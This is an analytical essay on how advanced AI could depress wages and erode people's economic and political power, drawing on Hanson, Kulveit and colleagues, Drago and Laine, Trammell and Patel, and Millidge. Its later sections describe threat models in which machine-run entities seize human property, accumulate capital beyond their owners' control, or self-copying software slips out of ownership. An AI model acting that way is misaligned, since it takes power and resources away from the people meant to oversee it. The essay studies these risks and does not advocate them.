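Output goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months because a quarter of production, which used to depend on an input that grows by 1.5 percent a year, now depends on one that gets cheaper by a third a year. By the same numbers, once machines far outnumber workers, the machine population doubles about every ten months and the wage falls by nearly 30 percent a year.

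Hanson calls his growth figures conservative because faster growth doesn't speed up invention in his main model. But he assumes that companies can produce machines instantly and that nothing wears out, and he leaves out new kinds of jobs. He added that historical trends pointed to an economy doubling every one or two years from around 2025, but nothing like this has happened. AI hardware is already multiplying about as fast as the machines in his model, but it still does too few of the world's jobs to have the effect he calculated.

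The wage result rests on weaker assumptions than the growth result. It would still hold if the economy grew by only 5 percent a year, provided that machines could do every job and kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI measured a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI. If the pay for a $50-an-hour job had to follow that price, it would be less than $4 an hour after a year. Few jobs are in that position now, because most include something that AI can't do.

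### What if some work stays human?

Hanson's wage result reverses if a small amount of work stays reserved for humans. Some customers may want a human waiter or singer simply because they are human. If such work keeps a weight of 0.05, a fifth of what human labour had before, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. But wages rise with output, by roughly 30 percent a year on his numbers, instead of falling by about the same amount.

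In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson compares human jobs to land and machine jobs to a rising sea. While the sea climbs a steep shore, machines take over a few jobs at a time and make the remaining ones more valuable. Then the sea reaches a wide plateau of jobs that are about equally hard for machines, and a small further rise floods them all. In one example from the more detailed version of his model, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years.

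That version also shows what would keep wages up. In jobs at the boundary between human and machine work, pay is proportional to productivity, so someone three times as productive as a machine earns three times as much. As machines get cheaper, people move to jobs where their advantage is larger, which partly makes up for the fall in machine prices. If this advantage has a limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as machine prices.

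Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied this limit in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI means AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines learn to do increasingly complex ones. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough more complex tasks left for people, but if human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse when machines reach it. Their scenarios with full automation after 20 years and after five differ mostly in how long workers have before the collapse.

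Wages can also fall before machines can do everything. Workers who lose one task need equipment to do another, and if automation moves faster than investment, too many people compete for the tasks that are left. A fixed supply of resources such as land would make the fall worse. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the early years may therefore look reassuring, with machines spreading and pay rising, even if wages later collapse, so rising wages today are weak evidence about which scenario we are in.

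Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Power generation is presumably in the first group and live theatre in the second. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. A worker's pay then settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. That value doesn't have to keep falling, unlike the machine price in Hanson's model. But since computing power keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

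| Model | If machines can do every job | If people keep some of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Wages fall as fast as machine prices | Wages can rise with output |
| Korinek and Suh | Wages collapse, perhaps before the last task goes | Wages can rise for ever if harder tasks never run out |
| Restrepo | Wages settle at the value of the computing power that would replace the worker | Labour's share still goes to zero, because none of this work is a bottleneck |

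The models differ mainly on whether anything remains that only people can supply and whether buyers still want a lot of it. The first depends on what machines turn out to be able to do, which economics can't settle. The second depends on taste. For example, people pay to watch human chess players even though a phone could beat them, but hardly anyone pays extra for arithmetic done by hand.

### How the share can vanish without a pay cut

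Suppose that people earn 60 a year in total, and always will, while machines earn 40 for their owners in the first year. Machine income then grows by 30 percent a year. After $n$ years the human share is

$$\frac{60}{60 + 40 \times 1.3^{\,n}}$$

Human workers' share of income starts at 60 percent, then falls to 29 percent after five years, 10 percent after ten, 3 percent after fifteen and below 1 percent after about 19. In this scenario nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut, but workers could still end up worse off if machine owners bid up the price of land and energy, as Moravec feared.

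People's share of income is only a rough guide to how much others need their work. The crews who repair a power grid earn a tiny part of national income, but a country would lose far more than their wages if they all stopped working. People with 1 percent of the income could therefore have leverage if their jobs were bottlenecks. Restrepo's result is bleak because bottleneck jobs are the ones that become fully automated in his model economy, so in the end output would hardly change even if everyone went on strike at once.

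### The horse comparison

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Technology first made horses more useful, by giving them carriages to pull, and then replaced them with cars. Hanson says that many computer and robotics researchers expected something similar to happen to human workers.

The history of working horses shows how past success can mislead. For a century before tractors replaced them, new inventions had kept creating more work for horses. Then a tractor could do a horse's work for less than the horse cost to keep. No new job for horses covered the cost of feeding them, and farmers stopped breeding them. In Hanson's model, human wages can also fall below what a person needs to live on if machines cost less to keep.

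When a farmer replaced a team of horses with a tractor, he kept the savings. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, or shares in the companies that make those machines. In Hanson's model, people's total income can rise rapidly while their wages collapse, as long as they keep a constant fraction of the capital. Most people's living standards would then depend on who owns the machines, and Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect ownership to become extremely concentrated unless governments tax capital heavily.

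Breeders also decided how many horses there would be, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. A fall in wages doesn't remove the people already here, so the human population wouldn't follow demand for labor as the horse population did. Even the number of horses has recovered somewhat. The American Horse Council now counts more than six million, kept mostly for riding and sport, which gives some support to Hanson's point that people will pay for things they don't strictly need.

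Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can vote to tax the machines that replace them and use the money to support themselves. In most rich countries, they have already voted for pensions that support millions who no longer work.

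## Would people lose political power once their work was not needed?

A vote to tax the machines helps only if the government has to act on it. For most of history ordinary people had no vote, and a common explanation for why they got one is that rulers came to need their work, their taxes and their willingness to fight. If that is right, people could keep voting after machines took over their jobs, but with less and less effect.

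### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues made the fullest case for this worry in 2025. They call a system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
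2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
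5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and political influence brings in money.
6. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the second claim. Suppose a government wanted to starve a rebellious province. Voters might remove it at the next election, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit control. But well before then it would need clerks to draft the orders, drivers to turn back the food lorries and soldiers to guard the roads, and some of them would refuse or do the job badly. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit control. They think it may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

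In the economy, people exercise implicit control through pay and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for work about 60 percent. People earn money by making things for one another and influence what gets made next through their spending, so shops stock coffee without anybody voting for it. As the labour share falls, most people lose this influence unless they get money some other way. Kulveit and colleagues add that the change would reinforce itself. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, students stop learning it and firms stop teaching it, which makes the machines necessary.

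Culture is a stranger case. Until now ideas could spread only through people, which limited how harmful they could be, because a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on much of what people read, a ruinous idea might spread anyway. The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. This is rather weak evidence, since Sydney's spread still depended on people, who wrote the stories because other people loved reading them.

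Governments need people as taxpayers, as police and soldiers, and as the officials and judges who apply the law. AI could reduce all three needs. The loss of human soldiers would probably matter most, because a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that worries about this has to limit its demands.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let one system correct another, as when governments regulate markets, can spread harm just as well. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence legislation and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that fixing one system can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on the government for nearly everything, while it no longer depends on them for revenue. In Emerson's terms, that relation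 is about as lopsided as one can get. Taxing the machines, the remedy that horses lacked, may therefore protect people's incomes while weakening their influence over the state that pays them.

The paper describes a milder and a more severe outcome. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off and may even get richer, but they have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get necessities in a rich economy because machine-run businesses outbid them, as Moravec feared. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm. The first outcome could easily happen without the second. A retired couple with a good pension, for example, live comfortably with almost no influence on the economy. They would fall into the second only if somebody or something wanted what they have and the law stopped protecting them.

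All of this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so making each system obedient would not prevent it. That makes the argument harder to dismiss than most stories about machine takeover. The argument also leaves open who would be in charge at the end, because it covers how people lose leverage in much more detail than who gains it.

### The intelligence curse

Some governments, called *rentier states*, already don't need their people's work because they live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on workers. A government that taxes workers gets richer when it builds schools, courts and roads. One that sells oil needs roads to the port, but it gains much less from schools. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) build on this example. They expect labour-replacing AI to put every government and large company in the same position as an oil-funded government,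 leaving them no incentive to invest in people. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

Drago and Laine doubt that customers' preference for human workers would help much, though it could keep wages up in Hanson's model. They argue that parents would probably prefer a human teacher but would have no money, and the state would have no financial reason to pay for the school.

Drago and Laine also suggest judging whether the curse has arrived by the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. In 2022 taxes on all companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI companies grew to levels like those, the government would have begun to resemble an oil state. They expect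 the effect to be worse than with oil, partly because oil runs out, which gives even an autocrat a reason to develop other industries, and partly because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

### Does oil make governments ignore their people?

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the basic claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports was associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities didn't. Ross examined several possible reasons: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy off its critics, pays for security forces, and makes a country richer without the changes in education and work that usually come with wealth.

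Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that studies like this had confused cause and effect. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. So they compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that resource wealth held democracy back. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they judged that at most eight might have suffered politically.

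Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that most of those two centuries couldn't test the claim. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and began to receive the money. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at about the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person count as producers.

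Andersen and Ross also objected to the tally of 53 states because it had no comparison group. Most oil states did become a little more democratic, but countries without oil improved much more, so the oil states' small gains are not evidence that oil was good for democracy.

Andersen and Ross seem to have the stronger argument, because the effect appears when the theory predicts, once governments themselves collect the money. By the same reasoning, a country that buys its AI services from abroad would be more like an oil producer of the 1950s than a rentier state, because the profits would go to foreign companies and perhaps a foreign treasury.

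However, nearly all of this evidence is about dictatorships lasting longer, rather than democracies becoming dictatorships. Ross reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

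Norway, the usual example, shows that a good democracy can handle a windfall. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for more than sixty years when it struck oil, and it put the money into a public fund that now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine accept the example but doubt that many countries could copy it. The example is also limited because Norway's government has never stopped needing its people. If oil brings in about 30 percent of its revenue, about 70 percent comes from elsewhere, much of it from Norwegians' work and spending.

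Autocracies vary widely in how much of their resource wealth reaches the public. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was 263 per thousand in 1971 and still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil wealth when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan faced a left-wing rebellion when he took power in 1970.

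This finding offers some hope, because the Omanis got hospitals even though they contributed little to the treasury. Drago and Laine don't expect the same to happen with AI. A ruler who gives way under threat can return to repression later, and they think AI surveillance would expose plots early and cheap armed drones might defeat any uprising that did start.

### War, revolt and the vote

The sociologist Charles Tilly explained how people came to have influence over governments in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which follows Europe's rulers over a thousand years. Rulers had to fight wars, so they needed money, recruits and supplies. Their subjects didn't want to hand these over, and rulers often had to offer something in return, such as a parliament with a say over taxes. By Tilly's count, Europe had around five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and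 about twenty-five in 1900, so rulers who raised too little were quite likely to lose their state.

But Tilly also found that rulers didn't always bargain with the people they needed, or give them anything in return. In the rich trading cities of the Netherlands, rulers made deals with merchants. In Russia and Brandenburg-Prussia, where there was less money, they relied on landlords to extract what they needed from the peasants.

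The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed a different mechanism in "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000). In their theory, elites give people the vote to prevent a revolution, because the poor would not believe a promise of money alone. To use invented numbers, suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, and that a successful revolt would be worth 50 to them. If the rich offer 10 a year for ever, the poor expect the payments to stop once the danger has passed, so they value the offer at only 10 and revolt. If the rich instead offer the vote, which is hard to take back, the poor can collect 10 every year, or 100 over the decade, so they don't revolt.

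Britain is their main case. The Reform Act of 1832, passed after two years of riots, raised the number of voters from about 490,000 to about 810,000. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly that he was reforming to avoid a revolution. A second Act in 1867 raised the number from about 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found more direct evidence in the Swing Riots of 1830, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines. They mapped the riots around 244 English constituencies and found that those with more riots within ten kilometres were more likely to elect reformers the following year.

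This theory is partly reassuring. If the vote is meant to outlast the threat that won it, people might keep it after they stop being dangerous, as British farm labourers have. But Acemoglu and Robinson later added that elites may overthrow democracy by force when they have little enough to lose from a coup. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin, but the coup collapsed within days because civil servants wouldn't carry out its leaders' orders and a general strike shut down the city. With automated offices and power stations, neither form of resistance would have been possible.

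In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage used two centuries of tax records from twenty countries and found that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly when they were conscripting mass armies. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Giving poor people the vote did not by itself have nearly as large an effect. Scheve and Stasavage put this down to an argument about fairness, that the rich should at least contribute money if the poor had to send their sons to fight. People won that argument by pointing to a sacrifice the state had asked of them, not purely through leverage, so they could not make the same argument about a war that drones fought.

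Most rich countries have since given up mass armies, which partly tests the central premise. The United States ended the draft in 1973. Top tax rates fell a long way in the following decades, as Scheve and Stasavage would expect. But citizens kept the vote, and public social spending in rich countries is now about a fifth of GDP, roughly double its share in 1960. People can evidently keep their political rights when the state no longer needs them as soldiers, at least while it still needs them as workers and taxpayers.

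### What happened when workers became scarce

If people have power because rulers need their work, they should have gained power when workers suddenly became scarce. The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, killed at least a third of the population within about five years.

The results in England roughly matched the theory. In 1351 Parliament ordered labourers to work for the wages they had earned before the plague, but lords who were short of workers readily hired runaways from other manors. Real wages about doubled over the following century, and by 1500 serfdom had mostly disappeared.

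East of the river Elbe, by contrast, lords who were short of workers eventually forbade peasants to leave and demanded more unpaid labour from them. In 1649 a Russian law code tied peasants to the land for good. The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 that where land is plentiful and people are few, a free peasant can farm for himself, so a landlord gets workers only by taking away their freedom to leave. The historian Robert Brenner argued a few years later that scarcity couldn't explain the outcome, since workers were scarce in both halves of Europe, and that the outcome depended on how well peasants and lords were each organised.

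The comparison is imperfect because the plague was probably milder in parts of the east, and serfdom there tightened mostly after 1500, when lords could sell grain abroad. But it does show a gap in the premise. Being needed made peasants more valuable to whoever controlled them, but it gave the peasants power only where they could leave.

Losing their usefulness would also protect people from being enslaved for their labor, since nobody will use slaves for work that a machine does more cheaply. They would instead be in danger of being neglected, or evicted by someone who wanted the land.

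### People who already live without work

Retired people do no paid work, but politicians fear losing their votes. This counts against a crude version of the premise, in which anyone whose work is not needed loses influence. In the 2020 American presidential election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. Since the early 2010s, British governments have mostly kept a promise to raise the state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent. Full-time parents and disabled people who do no paid work can vote too.

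Pensioners keep the vote without working, but their position depends on people who do work. Workers' taxes and contributions pay for most pensions. Workers accept this partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and partly because pensioners paid in when they worked. The police officers who would have to keep pensioners away from polling stations are workers too, and many of them have elderly relatives. The example therefore refutes the idea that each group has to earn its own rights, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody worked.

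Until 1918, a man in Britain who accepted poor relief could lose his vote, on the reasoning that people who lived on public money shouldn't help decide how to spend it. That reasoning might return if most people lived on public money.

Kuwait is a better test because oil funds the state, so citizens' benefits don't come out of other citizens' pay. Most employed citizens work for the government, and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Citizens receive generous benefits, and for decades they had an elected parliament that was unusually lively for the region. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but the benefits continued. This looks very much like relative disempowerment, though Kuwait was never a full democracy and its emirs had suspended parliament before.

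Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's highest court ruled that the dividend must compete with other spending for money in the budget. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore it in full, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula would give. Voters still have influence there, but they have learned that a payment from the state is less secure than a wage they could strike for.

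Society could probably afford to support people whose work was no longer needed. If machines raised output tenfold, a tenth of it would be enough to give everybody today's average income. Whoever controlled the other nine tenths could easily afford to give that much, and it might keep people comfortable, but it wouldn't give them any power to demand the income.

### Is democracy a fad?

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) draws on long-run history to estimate a chance of about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still exist. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them have been dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, and many trends have lasted that long and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting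 in Europe.

He also takes a reason to expect the reversal from Acemoglu and Robinson's work. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, because a government can easily divide up an estate. Industry made elites less afraid of voters, because a factory is harder to divide, its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad, and factory owners benefit from public schools. Meanwhile, crowded cities and mass armies made elites more afraid of refusing people the vote. Garfinkel expects automation to undo both changes. If most people live on welfare and a few live on investments, redistribution becomes simple and very tempting, so the owners have a great deal to lose from elections. If machines also handle the policing, the owners have little to fear from crowds.

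The argument from five thousand years of history is weaker than it sounds. Almost all of the states in that record were poor and agrarian, so they are closer to one long trial of one kind of society than to thousands of separate trials. Some trends also last. Christianity and Islam, as Garfinkel himself points out, have been spreading for well over a thousand years.

His causal argument is better, but it depends on which part of industrialisation helped democracy. Boix, a political scientist writing for the *Oxford Handbook of Governance of AI*, credits rising living standards as well as changes in where people lived and what jobs they did. Automation would reverse the change in jobs, but it might make people much richer. Democracy could do well if it depends mostly on people being educated and comfortable, but probably won't if it depends on their ability to disrupt the economy by striking.

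One kind of work might remain even then. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, argues that people would still have to decide what the machines are for. Instructions written in 2035 might not suit the same society in 2050 if it had come to care more about animals, for example. Somebody would have to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to the public and change the instructions. In a society where everyone has a say, this would employ a lot of people. But these jobs exist only because the public already has power, so they can't protect that power. Francois admits that an elite could shut everyone else out, and notes that Soviet leaders ruled for decades after losing their people's cooperation, even without intelligent robots.

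### Would people let it happen?

In most of these accounts the public does little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this is their main mistake. The feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe only makes things worse, as lost jobs lead to lost influence, which leads to more lost jobs. Real societies also have *negative feedback*, which counteracts change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a room that gets too warm. People notice what is happening to them, argue about who is to blame, and organise.

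Jedlička's historical examples of resistance are the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812) and the Swing rioters. His recent examples include the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects more resistance because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and because people tend to resist when they feel somebody is taking away their freedom. He imagines societies splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and radicals who want to stop it. He also doubts that the whole world would drift in the same direction, since Europe, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions.

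Jedlička's title refers to a *social singularity*, an upheaval that people cause because they believe a *technological singularity* is coming. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI advances so far that ordinary prediction fails. The upheaval could come first and prevent it, in which case belief in the forecast would have helped make the forecast false.

Polls from 2026 suggest that people are worried about AI rather than content to drift into irrelevance. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But these opinions have little effect unless they lead to action, and many of those who tell pollsters that AI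 is moving too fast will go on using it at work because their colleagues do.

Kulveit and colleagues could grant most of this. They say that people can still intervene, and they never claimed that everyone would be happy about the process. They would probably reply that resistance depends on people's work being needed, and that automation removes that need. The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios couldn't make their shows without them. If a studio can, a strike gives writers little leverage. People can riot whether or not anybody needs them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and policing to keep order. Jedlička thinks they assume this too easily. He concedes, though, that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long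 time before any uprising.

The Swing Riots give some support to both sides. They didn't keep threshing machines off English farms for good, and the government transported hundreds of rioters to Australia. But if Aidt and Franck are right, the riots helped bring about the Reform Act. Resistance that fails to stop a machine can still change who has a say in what happens afterwards, provided it comes while the authorities have something to fear.

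The best time for people to act would therefore be early, while employers and governments still need most of them. But they may feel the least urge to act then, because in Korinek and Suh's scenarios wages can rise for years before they collapse.

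## Could people who own the machines keep control of them?

People whose work nobody needs might still own things. A landlord who can't mend a roof can still evict a tenant who can, and a railway's shareholders collect dividends without knowing how the signals work. If people owned the machines, they might not need the power to strike, because they could sell or scrap any machine that displeased them.

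### Retiring among the machines

Hanson has defended this hope for years. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he recalls asking his students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. He thinks they chose badly, and compares the choice to picking a country to retire to. Retirees want friends, low prices and neighbours who don't steal. They don't look for a sickly population or check how residents answer surveys about their values. By the same reasoning, people with no useful skills left could live well among far more capable robots, as long as the robots respected their savings.

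He expects the robots to protect those savings out of self-interest, provided they use the same law among themselves as with people. Suppose two robot firms rely on a court to enforce their contracts. If the court lets someone take the pensioners' shares because pensioners are weak, each firm learns that it could lose its own property if it becomes weak. Both will then lend less and spend more on guards. Seizing the shares would therefore cost the robots something, possibly more than the shares are worth.

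In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of a person's descendants alive among much richer neighbours. A thousand dollars growing at 5 percent a year for a century becomes about $131,000.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks there is even less to fear. His *The Age of Em* replies to Hanson's book of the same name, which describes a world where computer emulations of human brains, or "ems", do nearly all the work while ordinary people own much of the economy. Caplan says the ems would dominate people no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders, and asks whether anyone should pity General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars.

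But Caplan also found the weakest point in Hanson's argument. Ems would think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing people's property, and a year contained about a hundred generations, the chance of a seizure within the year would be

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry.

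Caplan's calculation assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation. The risk might fall, because a legal system that has lasted fifty generations has probably survived some bad ones. Still, people's property rights would have to last through far more machine history than any human legal system has had to survive.

### Who would own everything?

Even if the law held, it might protect the wealth of very few people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each new one earns less and workers earn more. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

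Unlike a hammer, a robot can work without a person to use it. Once machines can do all the work, adding more of them no longer makes workers scarce, and the share of income going to the machines' owners rises towards 100 percent.

Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth is now. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel's illustrative figure for a fully automated economy is 0.95, before allowing for the rich saving more and investing better.

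Owning a house wouldn't help much. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots. The fastest-growing companies also tend to be private, so small savers can't buy into them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without a steep worldwide tax on capital, the people who were richest when the change came, or their heirs, would end up owning nearly everything.

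Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share would fall to zero. If people are still better than machines at anything, the share can reach zero only if capital grows without limit. Owners keep building machines only while the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want 3 percent, a new machine has to earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If it would earn less, owners stop building, perhaps with capital taking 70 or 80 percent of income.

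He may be right about where the process would stop. Robots that could copy themselves every year, as Forethought expects, would easily exceed a 33 percent threshold, but probably only until land or energy ran short. A labour share of 20 or 30 percent would still be at most half of today's, so workers would have little more leverage if he is right.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology writer Ben Thompson asks why anyone would mind not owning robots if robots supplied everything people wanted. He also expects people to keep paying for other people's company and art, and notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later without leaving the rest idle. This is a good answer to the fear of poverty, but, like the expectation of Butler's contented Erewhonians that the machines would feed them well,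 it doesn't show that people would stay in control.

Thompson's other, stronger objection is that it would be odd for AI to become so capable and still obey human owners under the property laws of 2025. This is also Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection in *Dos Capital*. He says Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily if people remain the main owners of capital, can invest sensibly in a world of much cleverer minds, and never have their claims refused. He sees no reason to grant any of this, especially when their essay proposes taxing fortunes away. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

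Hanson's retirees are safe only if the machines need a legal system to deal with one another, and Yudkowsky pictures machines that don't. Who is right probably depends on whether there are many machine-run businesses that have to trust one another or a few systems that can seize property without consequence.

### How a small share grows

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would lose power even if the law still protected their property and nobody seized it. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and ran the government at the start of the Industrial Revolution but had only minor influence by the end.

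Part of the trouble was that capital changed form. Factories and railways grew much faster than farms, and most of the growth went to new firms. A duke could have sold his fields and spread the money across many businesses, but even now nobody can buy a share of every new firm, and the best ones often grow from their own profits without outside investors.

Landlords also knew less about industry than about farming. A landlord who knew what a field yielded could charge a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus. He didn't know what a cotton mill on the same land would earn, so he asked too little and the mill owner kept the difference. Millidge expects human investors to make the same mistake with AI agents, which would build up their own capital from what the investors failed to collect. If the original owners lost 1 percent of their share in each round of growth, they would have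 half of it left after 69 rounds. He thinks the actual loss in a changing economy is far larger.

Differences in spending would have the same effect without any leak. Suppose people hold 99 percent of all capital and machine-run entities hold 1 percent. Both earn 10 percent a year. The machine-run entities reinvest all of it, while people spend 3 of the 10 points on food, holidays and so on, so their capital grows by only 7 percent. The two holdings are equal when

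$$99 \times 1.07^{\,n} = 1.10^{\,n}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.10/1.07)} \approx 166 \text{ years}$$

Hardly anyone would notice for a long time, because the machines' share of the economy would be only about 4 percent after fifty years and 14 percent after a hundred. By the time the machines held half, people would still be far richer than at the start, with about 75,000 times as much capital.

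The date depends on the assumptions. If the machine-run entities invested a little better and earned 12 percent, the shares would be equal after about 101 years. If everyone earned 40 percent and people still spent 30 percent of their income, it would take about 51 years. A yearly tax of about 3 percent on machine-owned capital would stop the change. Whether people could collect that tax depends on their political power, and collecting it would presumably be easier while the machines held 1 percent than when they held 40 percent.

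Above all, none of this can start unless machine-run entities can own property and keep what they earn. Under current law, an AI system is something people own. If an AI ran a whole company and reinvested all its profits, the company would still belong to its shareholders, and its capital would count as part of the 99 percent. Arbel and colleagues point out that Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons.

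This barrier has gaps, however. A charitable foundation has no shareholders, so if its trustees always followed a machine's advice, the machine would come close to owning the foundation's property. Trammell and Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to collect a growing share of all income. American law makes foundations pay out 5 percent of their assets a year. In the first example, they would then grow more slowly than people's capital, but with returns of 40 percent, the rule would barely slow them down.

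Owners could also lose control of software that copies itself. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) explains that property law depends on tracing things to an owner, and that the law can assign abandoned property to someone new. Self-copying software that earned money would strain those rules, since it might be hard to tell who owned it. The law could still assign the money to a person, but only after someone had found it.

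### What happened to idle owners?

Caplan's example of shareholders is less comforting than it looks, because shareholders can own a company without controlling it. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, a study of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They judged that managers controlled 44 percent of the companies, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, held about a third of one percent of its stock. Shareholders in these companies still collected dividends, but the managers in effect chose their own successors.

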